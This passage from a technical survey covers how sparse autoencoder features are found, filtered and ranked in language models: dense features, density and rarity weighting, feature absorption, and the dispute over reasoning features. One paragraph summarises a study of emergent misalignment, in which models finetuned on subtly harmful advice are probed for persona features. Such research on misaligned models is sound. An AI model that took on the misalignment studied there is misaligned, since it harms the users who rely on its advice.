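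### One signal, many ways to divide it

The PCA (principal component analysis) class shows that a signal can be real even when the features representing it are partly arbitrary. The first principal component is the direction in which the model's activity varies most. In Gemma 2 2B, two dense features pointing in opposite directions represent most of this component. Sun and colleagues couldn't readily interpret the pair, and it persisted when they changed the dictionary's size or sparsity.

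In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several SAEs on each of ten language models, changing only the random starting point. At the middle layer, the first component accounted for 70–99.9% of the variation, largely because a few tokens have enormous activations. The component is a fixed property of the model, but SAEs with different starting points often rebuilt it from different features.

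For example, a feature with direction (1, 0) can reconstruct the vector (6, 0) with an activation of 6. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also do this, with activations of 5 each, because their vertical parts cancel. So can a pair with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), with activations of 3.75 each. All three reconstructions are perfect, and TopK gives no reason to prefer one if it allows at least two active features.

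Each dictionary had 38–106 features partly aligned with the component. At most 2.6% of them had a close match in another run, compared with 44–68% of all features. Features almost parallel to the component recurred in every run, but half of the dictionaries had none. Gemma 2 2B had two, which fits the pair Sun and colleagues found.

Adding a small penalty on activation size favours the single feature in the example, since 6 is less than 10 or 7.5. When Delisle and Tan did this for GPT-2, the share of partly aligned features with a match rose from 3% to 72%, while reconstruction hardly changed. So the training rule caused much of the disagreement between runs.

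These features aren't always dense; in Llama 3.1, they fire almost only on the first token. However, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports the same pattern for dense features, which differ individually between training runs but span the same space of directions. Interpreting a dense feature on its own is therefore risky. If the model tracks position in the sentence and position in the paragraph, one SAE might learn a feature for each, while another learns two mixtures of them. Both could reconstruct the activity equally well, but only the first SAE's features would be easy to label.

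### Training dense features away

Some researchers have changed the training objective so that dense features don't form. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that the usual penalty for JumpReLU dictionaries depends only on the average density of the features. One feature that fires on half of all tokens costs as much as 50 features that each fire on 1%. They added a term that grows with the square of the density. If *p*ᵢ is the density of feature *i*, the new penalty is proportional to

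$$\sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

where *p*₀ sets the density at which the extra term becomes important. With *p*₀ = 0.1, the feature that fires on half of all tokens costs 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, while the 50 rare features together cost only 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55.

The researchers tested the new penalty on dictionaries of 131,000 features for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It largely eliminated dense features and barely changed the densities of the rest, but it made reconstruction slightly worse. The average interpretability of the features showed no clear pattern. When the researchers weighted features by how often they fire, though, dictionaries trained with the penalty tended to score better than standard JumpReLU ones.

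That improvement may not mean the dictionaries describe the model better. Smith and colleagues warn that the penalty might just split a dense feature into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret. Commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the section of their report on this method, another researcher objected that dense features might be the axes of a space the model really uses, in which case splitting them would move the dictionary further from the model. The DeepMind researchers replied that this was plausible and they had shared the method as a proof of concept.

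The retraining experiment strengthens this objection because it traces dense features to the model's activity. It seems better to use such a penalty only when a tidy list of features matters more than a complete one. Gemma Scope 2 also penalises features that fire too often, so finding few dense features in its dictionaries wouldn't show that Gemma 3 has few dense signals.

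## How frequent features crowd a ranking and what filters remove

A dense feature can carry real information and still take up a place in the results when someone is looking for something else. For example, a feature that tracks the distance from the last full stop fires on texts about both bridges and tax law, so it appears in the results for either topic. Researchers can remove such features in several ways, but each can also remove the feature they want.

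### How each ranking gets crowded

Suppose a 20-token prompt activates three features:

| Feature | Activations | Maximum | Sum | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 500 on the first token | **500** | **500** | 1 |
| Dense | 3 on each of 18 tokens | 3 | 54 | **18** |
| Concept | 8 on each of two tokens | 8 | 16 | 2 |

The concept feature never ranks first when the first token is included. Hiding that token moves the feature to the top of the ranking by maximum activation. Lin says Neuronpedia offers this option because activations on the first token can drown out everything else. The dense feature still ranks higher by sum and by count, because its many weak activations add up.

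In theory, a contrast removes the first-token feature without a separate filter. Nothing comes before the first token, so its vector is the same in every prompt that opens with the same marker. Averaging over tokens can undo this when prompts differ in length. The feature's mean activation is 25 in a 20-token prompt but 12.5 in a 40-token one, so if the positive prompts have 20 tokens and the negative ones 40, the difference is 12.5 even though the feature responds identically to both. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, ranked features by mean difference over all tokens and found a group that fired most strongly on the first token. Steering with these features often introduced odd artefacts into the text and did little to produce the intended effect.

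Unequal prompt lengths also push positional features up the ranking. If a feature's activation grows by 0.1 with each token, its mean is 1.05 over 20 tokens and 2.05 over 40. With positive prompts of 40 tokens and negative prompts of 20, the gap is 1.0. A concept feature that fires at 5 on four tokens of every positive prompt and never on negative prompts has a gap of only 0.5. Differences in format have a similar effect, so comparing questions with statements will bring up features for question marks.

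Soo and colleagues also found that high-density features tended to dominate the differences between prompt sets despite having little relevance to the task. Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a dense feature's average activation varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 5. With ten prompts in each set, as in their published examples, the difference between the sets has a standard deviation of about 5 × √(2/10) ≈ 2.2, even for a feature unrelated to the concept. In a dictionary with 100 such features, about 19 would outrank a concept feature with a true difference of 2.

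### When attribution demotes frequent features

Ranking by attribution moves a dense feature down the list if the chosen output hardly depends on it. Comparing each feature's activation with its average also moves a dense feature down if it is only about as active as usual.

Neither helps when a dense feature affects the output. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found a feature for the letter M that fires on 15% of tokens. If it promotes words that start with M, it will get a high attribution when "Montgomery" is compared with "Albany", even though the feature doesn't explain how the model selects which state capital to name. Comparing "Montgomery" with "Madison" instead would cancel most of its effect.

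A large effect can also be a by-product of how the SAE divided up a signal. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text when they switched each one off. In five of their ten models, an average of 43.5–48 of the top 50 features had no match in a dictionary trained from a different starting point, compared with 19–27 of 50 features chosen at random. Most of the unmatched features at the top were the partly aligned ones that jointly rebuild the first principal component. When one of these is switched off, the stray parts of their directions no longer cancel. In four models, removing only the stray part worsened predictions by 88–100% as much as switching off the whole feature.

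Attribution estimates the effect of ablation, so it may well have the same problem. But Delisle and Tan tested only ablation and measured prediction in general, whereas comparing two specific words might cancel some of the damage.

Skipping the first token solves this in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduces the first component's share of the variation from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. A more general remedy is to exclude from the ranking any feature whose decoder direction partly aligns with the component. Delisle and Tan report that this filter works as well as training a new SAE with the component removed from its input. In the affected models, retraining raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

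### Dropping tokens and matching prompts

Guo and colleagues ignore the first token and keep all the features. Soo and colleagues delete every feature whose highest activation is on the first token, wherever else it fires. Their list of such features in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary includes one that also responds to newlines and one with a label about numerical notation, so a search after this deletion would miss both. Ignoring the token seems safer, though it leaves in any weak, patternless activations that first-token features have on later tokens.

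The same choice arises with chat templates and system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Activations on tokens before the user's message can't carry information about it, so dropping those tokens loses little. But later template tokens, such as the marker that opens the model's turn, can have activations that reflect the whole request. A feature for an upcoming refusal might fire only on these later tokens, and a filter that drops every template token would miss it.

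A researcher can match lengths by cutting all texts to the same number of tokens or by comparing only texts that already have the same number. Guo and colleagues sorted their prompts into groups with the same task, answer and length. When they pooled the groups within a task and regressed the output on a feature's activity, differences between the groups typically accounted for most of the result.

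Even a very well-matched contrast can rank many irrelevant features highly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained one copy of a model on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice. They ran both on the same 44 prompts, so prompt length and format matched exactly. They excluded the system-prompt tokens and ranked features by the difference in mean activation. In all four models they tried, most of the 200 features with the largest increases, and most of the 200 with the largest decreases, had no apparent connection with misalignment. These features concerned things like the structure of the conversation or single tokens. Those from early layers mostly concerned the structure of the prompt, and those from later layers the structure of the output. The researchers read the labels and kept about 30 candidates per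 model.

Negative prompts remove more features if they cover a wider range of text, as with the unrelated photograph that removed generic features from the image search. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) compares a collection of texts on one subject with collections on others, because many unwanted features are present in the target texts but not specific to them. Its first filter is deliberately loose and passes any feature that looks promising on at least one of three measures: how active it is in the target texts, how much more active it is there than elsewhere, and whether it is concentrated in particular chapters. A stricter second stage checks each remaining feature against passages from both the target and comparison texts.

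### Density thresholds

A density threshold needs no comparison prompts. A researcher runs the model on general text, counts the share of tokens ρᵢ on which each feature fires, and sets the score to zero if this share exceeds a limit θ:

$$D_i' = \begin{cases} D_i & \text{if } \rho_i \le \theta \\ 0 & \text{if } \rho_i > \theta \end{cases}$$

Soo and colleagues use an upper density limit of 1%. *ContextBench* (2025) drops features with densities above 2% or below 0.001%, to avoid features that are practically always on or always off. Both upper limits are much stricter than the 10% that usually defines a dense feature, but they still miss a feature that fires only on the first token of 1,024-token texts, which has a density of about 0.1%. First-token features therefore need their own filter.

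Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, combined a density threshold with a contrast. They were looking for features that show whether a model recognises a name:

1. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.
2. For each feature, they calculated how often it fired on the last token of known names and of unknown names, and took the difference.
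3. They did this separately for the four types of name and kept the lowest of the four differences, so that a feature that worked only for films couldn't win.
4. They excluded every feature that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and took the highest-scoring feature that remained in any layer.

The difference in step 2 removes features that fire equally often on both kinds of name. It can't remove a feature that separates the names well but also fires on ordinary words, because the score doesn't include the prompts' other tokens. Step 4 addresses this by also checking how often each feature fires on general text. This check could also exclude a good feature. If 3% of the tokens in general text were the last token of a name the model recognizes, a feature that fired on all of them would be too dense to qualify.

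Many generic features fall below the threshold and so pass the filter. When Soo and colleagues searched for features of praise, the highest-scoring feature after filtering was labelled as sentence starters and transitional phrases, ahead of the features for encouragement and admiration. A search for conspiracy theories returned a feature for the word "the". Since "the" makes up several percent of English text, a feature that passed the 1% limit presumably fires on only some of its occurrences.

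A filter based on labels can catch such features whatever their density. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a language model to read each feature's label and drop features about formatting, grammar or common words. The filter depends on accurate labels, and could discard a useful feature whose strongest examples happened to look like grammar.

Researchers also have to decide whether to filter before or after taking the top of the list. If 70 of the top 100 features are too dense, filtering afterwards leaves 30, while filtering first replaces those 70 with lower-ranked features that pass the filter. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), which looks for features of slang, points out that the order would change its results. It doesn't filter its top-100 lists. It excludes rare features only in a separate analysis of how well single features detect slang, where each feature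 must fire on at least 5% of slang tokens and at least ten times in all.

### Weighting features by rarity

A threshold treats a feature at 1.9% very differently from one at 2.1%. *Inverse document frequency*, a method that search engines have long used for words, lowers scores gradually instead. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, apply it to features. If *a*ᵢ is a feature's average activation on an item, *N* is the number of items in a reference collection, and *n*ᵢ is the number on which the feature fires, the weighted score is

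$$w_i = a_i \cdot \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{N}{1+n_i}\right)$$

In a collection of 1,000 texts, a feature that fires on all of them gets a weight of zero, one that fires on 499 gets 0.69, and one that fires on 9 gets 4.6. Multiplying activation by weight, a feature with an activation of 20 that fires on 499 texts scores 13.9, while a feature with an activation of 5 that fires on 9 texts scores 23. Because the formula counts texts and not tokens, it also removes features that fire on the first token of every text.

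Yang and colleagues used this to match items between databases, such as the same mathematical problem written for two different proof checkers. They compared the features active on each item and measured success by the *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages 1 for a correct match in first place, 1/2 for second place, and so on. With Gemma 2 9B, the weighting helped on every task:

| Task | Unweighted features | Weighted features |
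|---|---|---|
| Problems from Lean to Metamath | 0.095 | **0.661** |
| Problems from Lean to HOL Light | 0.493 | **0.898** |
| Terms from Arabic to English | 0.225 | **0.722** |
| Categories from NELL to DBpedia | 0.938 | **0.976** |

With the weighting, the features did better than the model's raw activity on every task, though they mostly did worse without it. The weighting alone wasn't enough, because a random dictionary with the same weighting did worse than the raw activity on every task.

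This is good evidence that common features can obscure informative ones, but the task was to match items, not to find the feature for a concept. The choice of reference collection would matter more in a search. For the mathematical problems, Yang and colleagues counted how often each feature fired among the candidate problems, so a general mathematics feature that fired on all of them would get a weight of zero, however rare it is in ordinary text. Someone searching for that feature would need a broader collection.

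*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) gives an example from a model that represents passages for a search engine. For a passage about the cost of living in the 1960s, a feature labelled "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" dominated the unweighted ranking. After weighting, the top feature was for financial and social benchmarks from around 1960. This is a single case, chosen as an illustration.

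Another option is to divide a feature's activation by its average activation in general text. A dense feature with an activation of 22 and an average of 20 scores 1.1, while a specific feature with an activation of 4 and an average of 0.02 scores 200. But very rare features can rank high even when they are barely active. One with an average of 0.0001 needs an activation of only 0.02 to score 200. The logarithm in the rarity formula makes this less likely.

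### General features are easy to filter out

All these methods penalise features for being common, which is a problem when the concept is common too. Sun and colleagues list features for the first letters R, M, T, D, I, U and C with densities between 11% and 16%. A 10% limit removes all of them but keeps narrower features, such as the one for "br", so someone studying how the model represents first letters would be left with the narrower ones.

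When Lin searched for the feature that fires on words starting with "z", he first raised the density limit because he expected a general feature for such words to be active in more texts than a feature for "zebra".

The feature he found fired on all 427 test words, but they all start with "z", so we can't tell from them how often it fires on other words. Words that start with "z" are rare in English, so a feature that fired only on them would easily pass a 1% limit. If the search really needed the looser setting, the feature probably fires on a good deal of other text too. Testing it on 427 words that start with other letters would show whether it does.

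### Absorption: a general feature falls silent

Raising the limit doesn't help if the general feature never fires on the prompt. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced this problem to the penalty on activations in SAE training. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1), so that its activity on "short" is (1, 1). Two features with these directions can rebuild this activity with activations of 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. Tilting the "short" feature to (0.71, 0.71), so that it includes the S direction, lowers the penalty to 1.41, because that feature can then rebuild the activity alone with an activation of 1.41. The S feature then can't fire on "short", although it still fires on other words that begin with S.

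Chanin and colleagues showed in a simulation that absorption depends on one feature implying another. The SAE recovered four artificial features perfectly when they occurred independently. But when the second feature occurred only together with the first, the SAE's feature for the first fired only if the second was absent. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this case.

A real example occurs at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. Feature 1085 is only about a fifth as well aligned with the S direction, but its activation on "short" is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect disappeared when the test was repeated with the S component removed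 from the feature.

To measure how common this is, they trained a classifier on the model's raw activations to recognise first letters. The *absorption rate* is the share of correctly classified words on which none of the main features for the letter activate and one other feature clearly carries the information. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where several features carry the information together or the main feature activates only weakly.

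Absorption makes strict filters risky in a search. Suppose feature 6510 fires on 19 of 20 positive prompts and on no negative ones, missing only a prompt that contains "short". A filter that requires activity on every positive prompt would drop it, even though its firing frequency differs by 0.95 between the two sets. A density limit adds to the risk, because the general feature usually fires more often than the specific one that absorbs it.

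### Features lost as prompts grow specific

Absorption is only part of a wider problem. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added up to five adjectives before the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel". Typically 20–60% of the features that had been active on the noun became inactive, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The share grew as they added adjectives.

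The main results come from a model with 270 million parameters, but the trend was similar in models with up to 27 billion. Some loss of features is unavoidable in TopK dictionaries, but other types lost features too.

Bolik and colleagues consider absorption an incomplete explanation for the losses, because dictionaries designed to reduce it showed broadly the same pattern. Absorption here would mean that "yellow shovel" activates a more specific feature, which replaces the one for "shovel". In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. If an expected feature is missing, repeating the search at earlier layers may therefore find it.

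A filter that requires a feature to be active on every prompt loses more features with each prompt added. If a feature had an independent 20% chance of being inactive on each prompt, it would pass a four-prompt filter 41% of the time. With a 40% chance, it would pass 13% of the time. These figures may be too pessimistic for the feature that best represents the concept, because the study counted every feature active on the noun, and the features that were lost had slightly less accurate labels than those that remained. Still, it seems wise to accept features that fire on most of the positive prompts.

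A very short prompt, such as the concept's name alone, may lack the context that a feature needs to fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that some features didn't reliably fire on published examples of their activating texts, probably because the examples had been cut short. It excluded features that fired on fewer than 90% of these examples, which removed a larger share of features in larger dictionaries.

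### How much a filter misses

A stricter filter removes more clutter but also more of the features that matter. Researchers have measured versions of this trade-off, but apparently not for the density limits they use in searches.

Chanin and colleagues compared SAEs that let different numbers of features fire per token. When few could fire, the first-letter features rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. When more could fire, the pattern reversed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same tradeoff in artificial data, where the true features are known. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the activations. So even without a filter, some features will miss the concept or fire without it.

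*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to testing a filter, but in a game-playing agent rather than a language model. It selects every feature whose precision for a concept exceeds a threshold, then measures how often at least one of them fires when the concept is present. This recall stayed high as the threshold rose. However, a group of features can be much less precise than its members. Suppose ten features all fire on the same 80 correct cases, and each also fires on a different set of 20 wrong ones, with no overlap between the sets. Each feature has a precision of 80%, but together they fire on 80 correct cases and 200 wrong ones, a precision of 29%.

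Soo and colleagues admit that their filters are hard to evaluate, because what a feature means is a matter of interpretation. Testing the filters on first-letter features would avoid much of this difficulty, since it is clear which words start with S. A researcher could search for all 26 letters at several density limits and count how many known letter features each limit removes and how many irrelevant features it leaves. Without such a test, there is little basis for preferring a limit of 1% to one of 2% or 10%, so it makes sense to also search without a limit and read the labels of the features the filter would have removed.

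## Does a contrast find the concept or the words that come with it?

Density limits remove features that fire too often, but a feature for a cue can fire rarely, and almost only on the positive prompts. Researchers have debated this problem mostly for reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called *chain of thought*, and they tend to use the same few words, such as "Wait", which often comes before a correction.

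Researchers who search by contrast treat a large, consistent difference across many texts as evidence that a feature represents the concept. Critics reply that a feature for a word that accompanies the concept, such as "wait" in reasoning texts, would show the same difference. Ma and colleagues tested this objection on six open models and found no feature that met their definition of a reasoning feature.

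### Adding a few words to ordinary text

The researchers compared worked reasoning from two datasets, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions, with web text from the Pile. They cut every passage to 64 tokens and kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's *d*. They did this in 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, dataset or ranking score.

Their definition of a genuine reasoning feature has three conditions. The feature has to fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning. It also has to keep firing when a paraphrase changes the wording but not the logic. A contrast checks only the first condition. For the second, Ma and colleagues used *token injection*:

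1. They listed the words and short phrases on which a feature fired most strongly in the reasoning texts.
2. They inserted a few of these into 500 passages of web text. They tried eight ways of doing so, such as putting three tokens at the start or replacing random words.
3. They compared the feature's activations with those on unaltered web text, again using Cohen's *d*, and kept the largest of the eight effects.

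An effect of at least 0.8 counted as large, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and 0.2 to 0.5 as small. Ma and colleagues called features with weaker or statistically insignificant effects "context-dependent". These are the results for five of the configurations that used maths problems:

| Model and layer | Large | Medium | Small | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
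| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

In the 14 main configurations, 45–90% of the features showed at least a small effect. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43–96%. Keeping the best of eight attempts favours lucky results, but with 500 passages in each group, chance alone should push fewer than 1% of features above 0.2.

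A small effect doesn't make a feature a word detector, though. Without the small effects, the range for the main configurations falls to 29–75%, and for the two Gemma 2 models it is only 8–20%. The averages can also mislead. In Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, injection raised the features' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a few strongly firing features probably account for much of the match in means.

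Many of the candidates were also weak to begin with. When Ma and colleagues ranked the features of Gemma 3 4B by ROC-AUC, the top 100 averaged 0.667, so a typical candidate fired more strongly on a reasoning passage than on a web passage only about two times in three. This may be partly due to the length of the passages, since 64 tokens leave little room for an argument.

The choice of web text for comparison matters too. Maths solutions differ from web pages in subject, format and tone, so this contrast was bound to find features that respond to those cues. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein used a closer match, running two Pythia models on the same maths problems with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. This holds the subject constant, although the prompts still differ in wording.

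### Counterexamples written by another model

Context-dependent features might still respond to a pattern more complex than a few words. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of them per configuration with the help of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model. Gemini received the tokens and passages that activated a feature most strongly and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote two kinds of text, five of each per round:

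- passages that contain the pattern but no reasoning, which counted against the feature if its activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning texts
- paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning passages that avoid the pattern, which counted against it if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum

The search stopped after ten rounds, or as soon as it had three successes of each kind. Gemini then gave a verdict based on all the evidence.

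None of the 248 features from the main configurations passed, and Gemini rated its confidence as high for 236 of them. None of the 126 additional features from the other configurations passed either.

Feature 163 of Gemma 3 4B, for example, fires on sentences that state a purpose and then the steps it requires. It fired on reasoning about how to explain image captioning, but also on travel directions that told tourists what they "first need to" do to reach temple ruins. It hardly fired on a paraphrase that opened with "Initial thoughts focused on why AI finds humor difficult".

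Whether the directions are a fair counterexample depends on what counts as reasoning. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) treats planning as one of five kinds of reasoning and defines it as organising actions toward a goal. The route to the ruins arguably fits that definition, in which case the feature fired correctly. The paraphrase is better evidence, but it reads like a report on someone's thinking, so it may have removed some of the reasoning along with the original wording.

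The test is also very hard to pass. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three successes. Even features for simple objects can stop activating when a few adjectives come before the noun. Running the test on a feature for something like the Golden Gate Bridge would show how often a good feature fails, but Ma and colleagues don't report doing this.

The results are strong evidence that none of these features is a clean detector of reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some features may still respond to both the cue and the reasoning, or that the model may spread reasoning over many features.

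### Why a sparse code might keep the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect cues. They describe the model's activity on a reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here **v**₁ is the direction of a cue that appears in every such text, and *a* is its strength. The random vector **g** represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It has a typical length of one and spreads evenly over *k* − 1 other directions. The dictionary is ideal, with one feature for each of the *k* directions, all at right angles to each other.

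With a penalty of λ on activations, the best code shrinks the value along each direction by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of *a* − λ/2. The varied part has a typical value of only *b*/√(*k* − 1) along each direction, so most of it disappears when *k* is large. The theorem says that the expected squared length of what remains is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

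Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so the code removes 0.2 from each value and leaves the cue with a strength of 0.8. If the varied part spreads over four directions, each has a typical value of 0.5 and about half of the squared length remains, but over 100 directions the typical value falls to 0.1 and only about 1% remains. A second theorem gives a similar result for TopK, which has too few active features to cover so many directions.

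Unlike absorption, this effect doesn't require one feature to imply another.

The theorem assumes that the cue is the only thing that reasoning texts have in common. If all changes of plan also shared a direction, however they were worded, a sparse code could keep that direction as easily as the cue. The dispute is over whether such directions exist, which the theorem can't settle. The theorem also doesn't model training, during which an SAE could learn a feature for any kind of reasoning that recurs often enough. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

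Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) give some evidence of such a direction in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that makes a reasoning model derived from it backtrack, meaning that the reasoning model abandons a line of thought and tries another. They report that properties of single tokens don't trivially explain the effect. They suspect that several directions control backtracking together, which would make it hard to find by searching for single features.

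### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, report 46 reasoning features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They began with the cues. They looked for words that the larger model DeepSeek-R1 uses much more in its chains of thought than people do in written solutions to the same problems, and chose ten that express uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then scored each feature by

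$$R_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\mathrm{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\mathrm{near}}}\,H_i^{0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\mathrm{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\mathrm{far}}}$$

Here μ is a feature's average activation, either near one of the ten words (from two tokens before to three after) or everywhere else. Dividing μ by its sum over all features gives the feature's share of the total activation. *H* measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. It is 1 if the feature fires equally around all of them and 0 if it fires around only one. A feature that fires equally around two words has an *H* of 0.30, which reduces the first term to 43% of its value.

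Both sides of this contrast come from the same chains of thought, so the contrast removes features for maths or formatting better than a comparison with web pages does. Galichin and colleagues reviewed the 200 highest-scoring features and kept the 46 that fitted uncertainty, exploration or reflection. *H* rules out features for a single word, but a feature for a hesitant tone would still score well.

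Their best evidence against a simple word detector comes from a comparison of SAEs. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, using ordinary text, then continued its training with the reasoning model, with reasoning text, or with both. They counted a feature as present if the new SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

| Model | Text | Top 200 features present | The 46 chosen features present |
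|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ordinary | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning | ordinary | 9% | 0% |
| Base | reasoning | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning | reasoning | 73–78% | 51–60% |

The base model processes the same "wait" and "perhaps" in the reasoning text, so features that merely detected these words should have appeared there too. Almost none of the features did, which suggests that they depend on something the model acquired when it learned to reason.

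That could still be a style of writing. The comparison also favours the last row, because the original SAE came from the reasoning model and had seen reasoning text. The SAEs in that row had also had an extra round of training. Features unrelated to reasoning might show the same pattern, and the results cover only features that had scored highly.

Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but ranked its features by their own contrast, so their results don't directly test the 46 features. Their dispute with Galichin and colleagues is mainly about interpretation. Galichin and colleagues also cite the effects of steering as evidence. Ma and colleagues argue that amplifying a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and so check its work more, even if the feature carries no information about checking.

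Cue and concept are hard to separate here because a model that reasons in writing reads its own words, so writing "wait" may help bring about the correction that follows. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that amplifying a feature for conversational surprise improved reasoning accuracy, although the feature represents a way of talking. A feature for a cue can therefore affect reasoning even if it isn't a reliable sign of it.

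### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

Rewards let a researcher sort texts by quality without choosing any words, so they might seem to avoid the problem. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many solutions and each receives a score. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activity on 1,000 high-scoring and 1,000 low-scoring solutions.

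They used the *silhouette score* to measure how well its features separated the two groups. The score is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters. It was 0.005 for all 16,384 features together, and rose to 0.79 when they kept only the features that individually separated the groups and projected them onto a two-dimensional map. But they chose those features and measured the separation on the same texts, which makes a high score much easier to reach.

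The good solutions were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453 for the bad ones. Of the good solutions, 99% gave a final answer in a box and 100% properly closed the reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the bad ones. A simple classifier using only these three cues reached a ROC-AUC of 0.70. One using the words and phrases of the text reached 0.83, or 0.75 on texts held out from training. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the contrast mostly tracked whether a solution was complete.

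Completeness clearly matters, but it may not explain as much as they suggest. The 0.70 varied widely between splits of the data (±0.20), and the word classifier stayed at about 0.83 after they removed digits and answer markers. So other words also distinguish the groups, and these could reflect the topic, the style or the quality of the reasoning.

They also tried a Llama Scope dictionary, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text, but none of its features passed the threshold for separating the groups. This suggests that the 0.79 came from fitting an SAE to these 2,000 texts, though it doesn't show whether the sorting by reward or just the similar training text was responsible. A fairer contrast would compare correct and incorrect solutions that are all finished and similar in length.

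### Prompts that separate the cue from the concept

In all these contrasts, the cue and the concept occur together in the positive prompts. Negative prompts that contain the cue are one remedy, but it also helps to have positive prompts that lack it. For backtracking, with "wait" as the cue, this gives four kinds of text:

| | With "wait" | Without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| **Backtracking** | Wait, the bridge is shut. We'll take the ferry. | The bridge is shut, so we'll take the ferry after all. |
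| **No backtracking** | Wait here for the ferry. | The ferry leaves from here. |

The effect of the concept is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of the cue is the average difference between the columns. Here are three invented features:

| Feature | Both | Concept only | Cue only | Neither | Simple contrast | Effect of concept | Effect of cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
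| The word "wait" | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | **5** |
| Backtracking | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | **4** | 0 |
| "Wait" as a change of plan | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **6** | 3 | 3 |

A simple contrast between "both" and "neither" ranks the backtracking feature last, while the four-way design ranks it first by the effect of the concept. The four-way design also identifies the third feature as a mixture. A pass-or-fail test might discard that feature, even though it distinguishes two uses of "wait".

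Wang and colleagues ran a test like this. For each of five kinds of reasoning, a language model wrote 500 passages, some with several typical cue words and some with none. The researchers used 400 of each set to choose one feature per kind, and they fixed the activation above which it counted as detecting the reasoning. A model then wrote two new versions of each of the remaining 100 passages, one with the reasoning but no cues and one with the cues but no reasoning. Because the feature and threshold were already fixed, the researchers could not pick whichever feature happened to do well on these controls.

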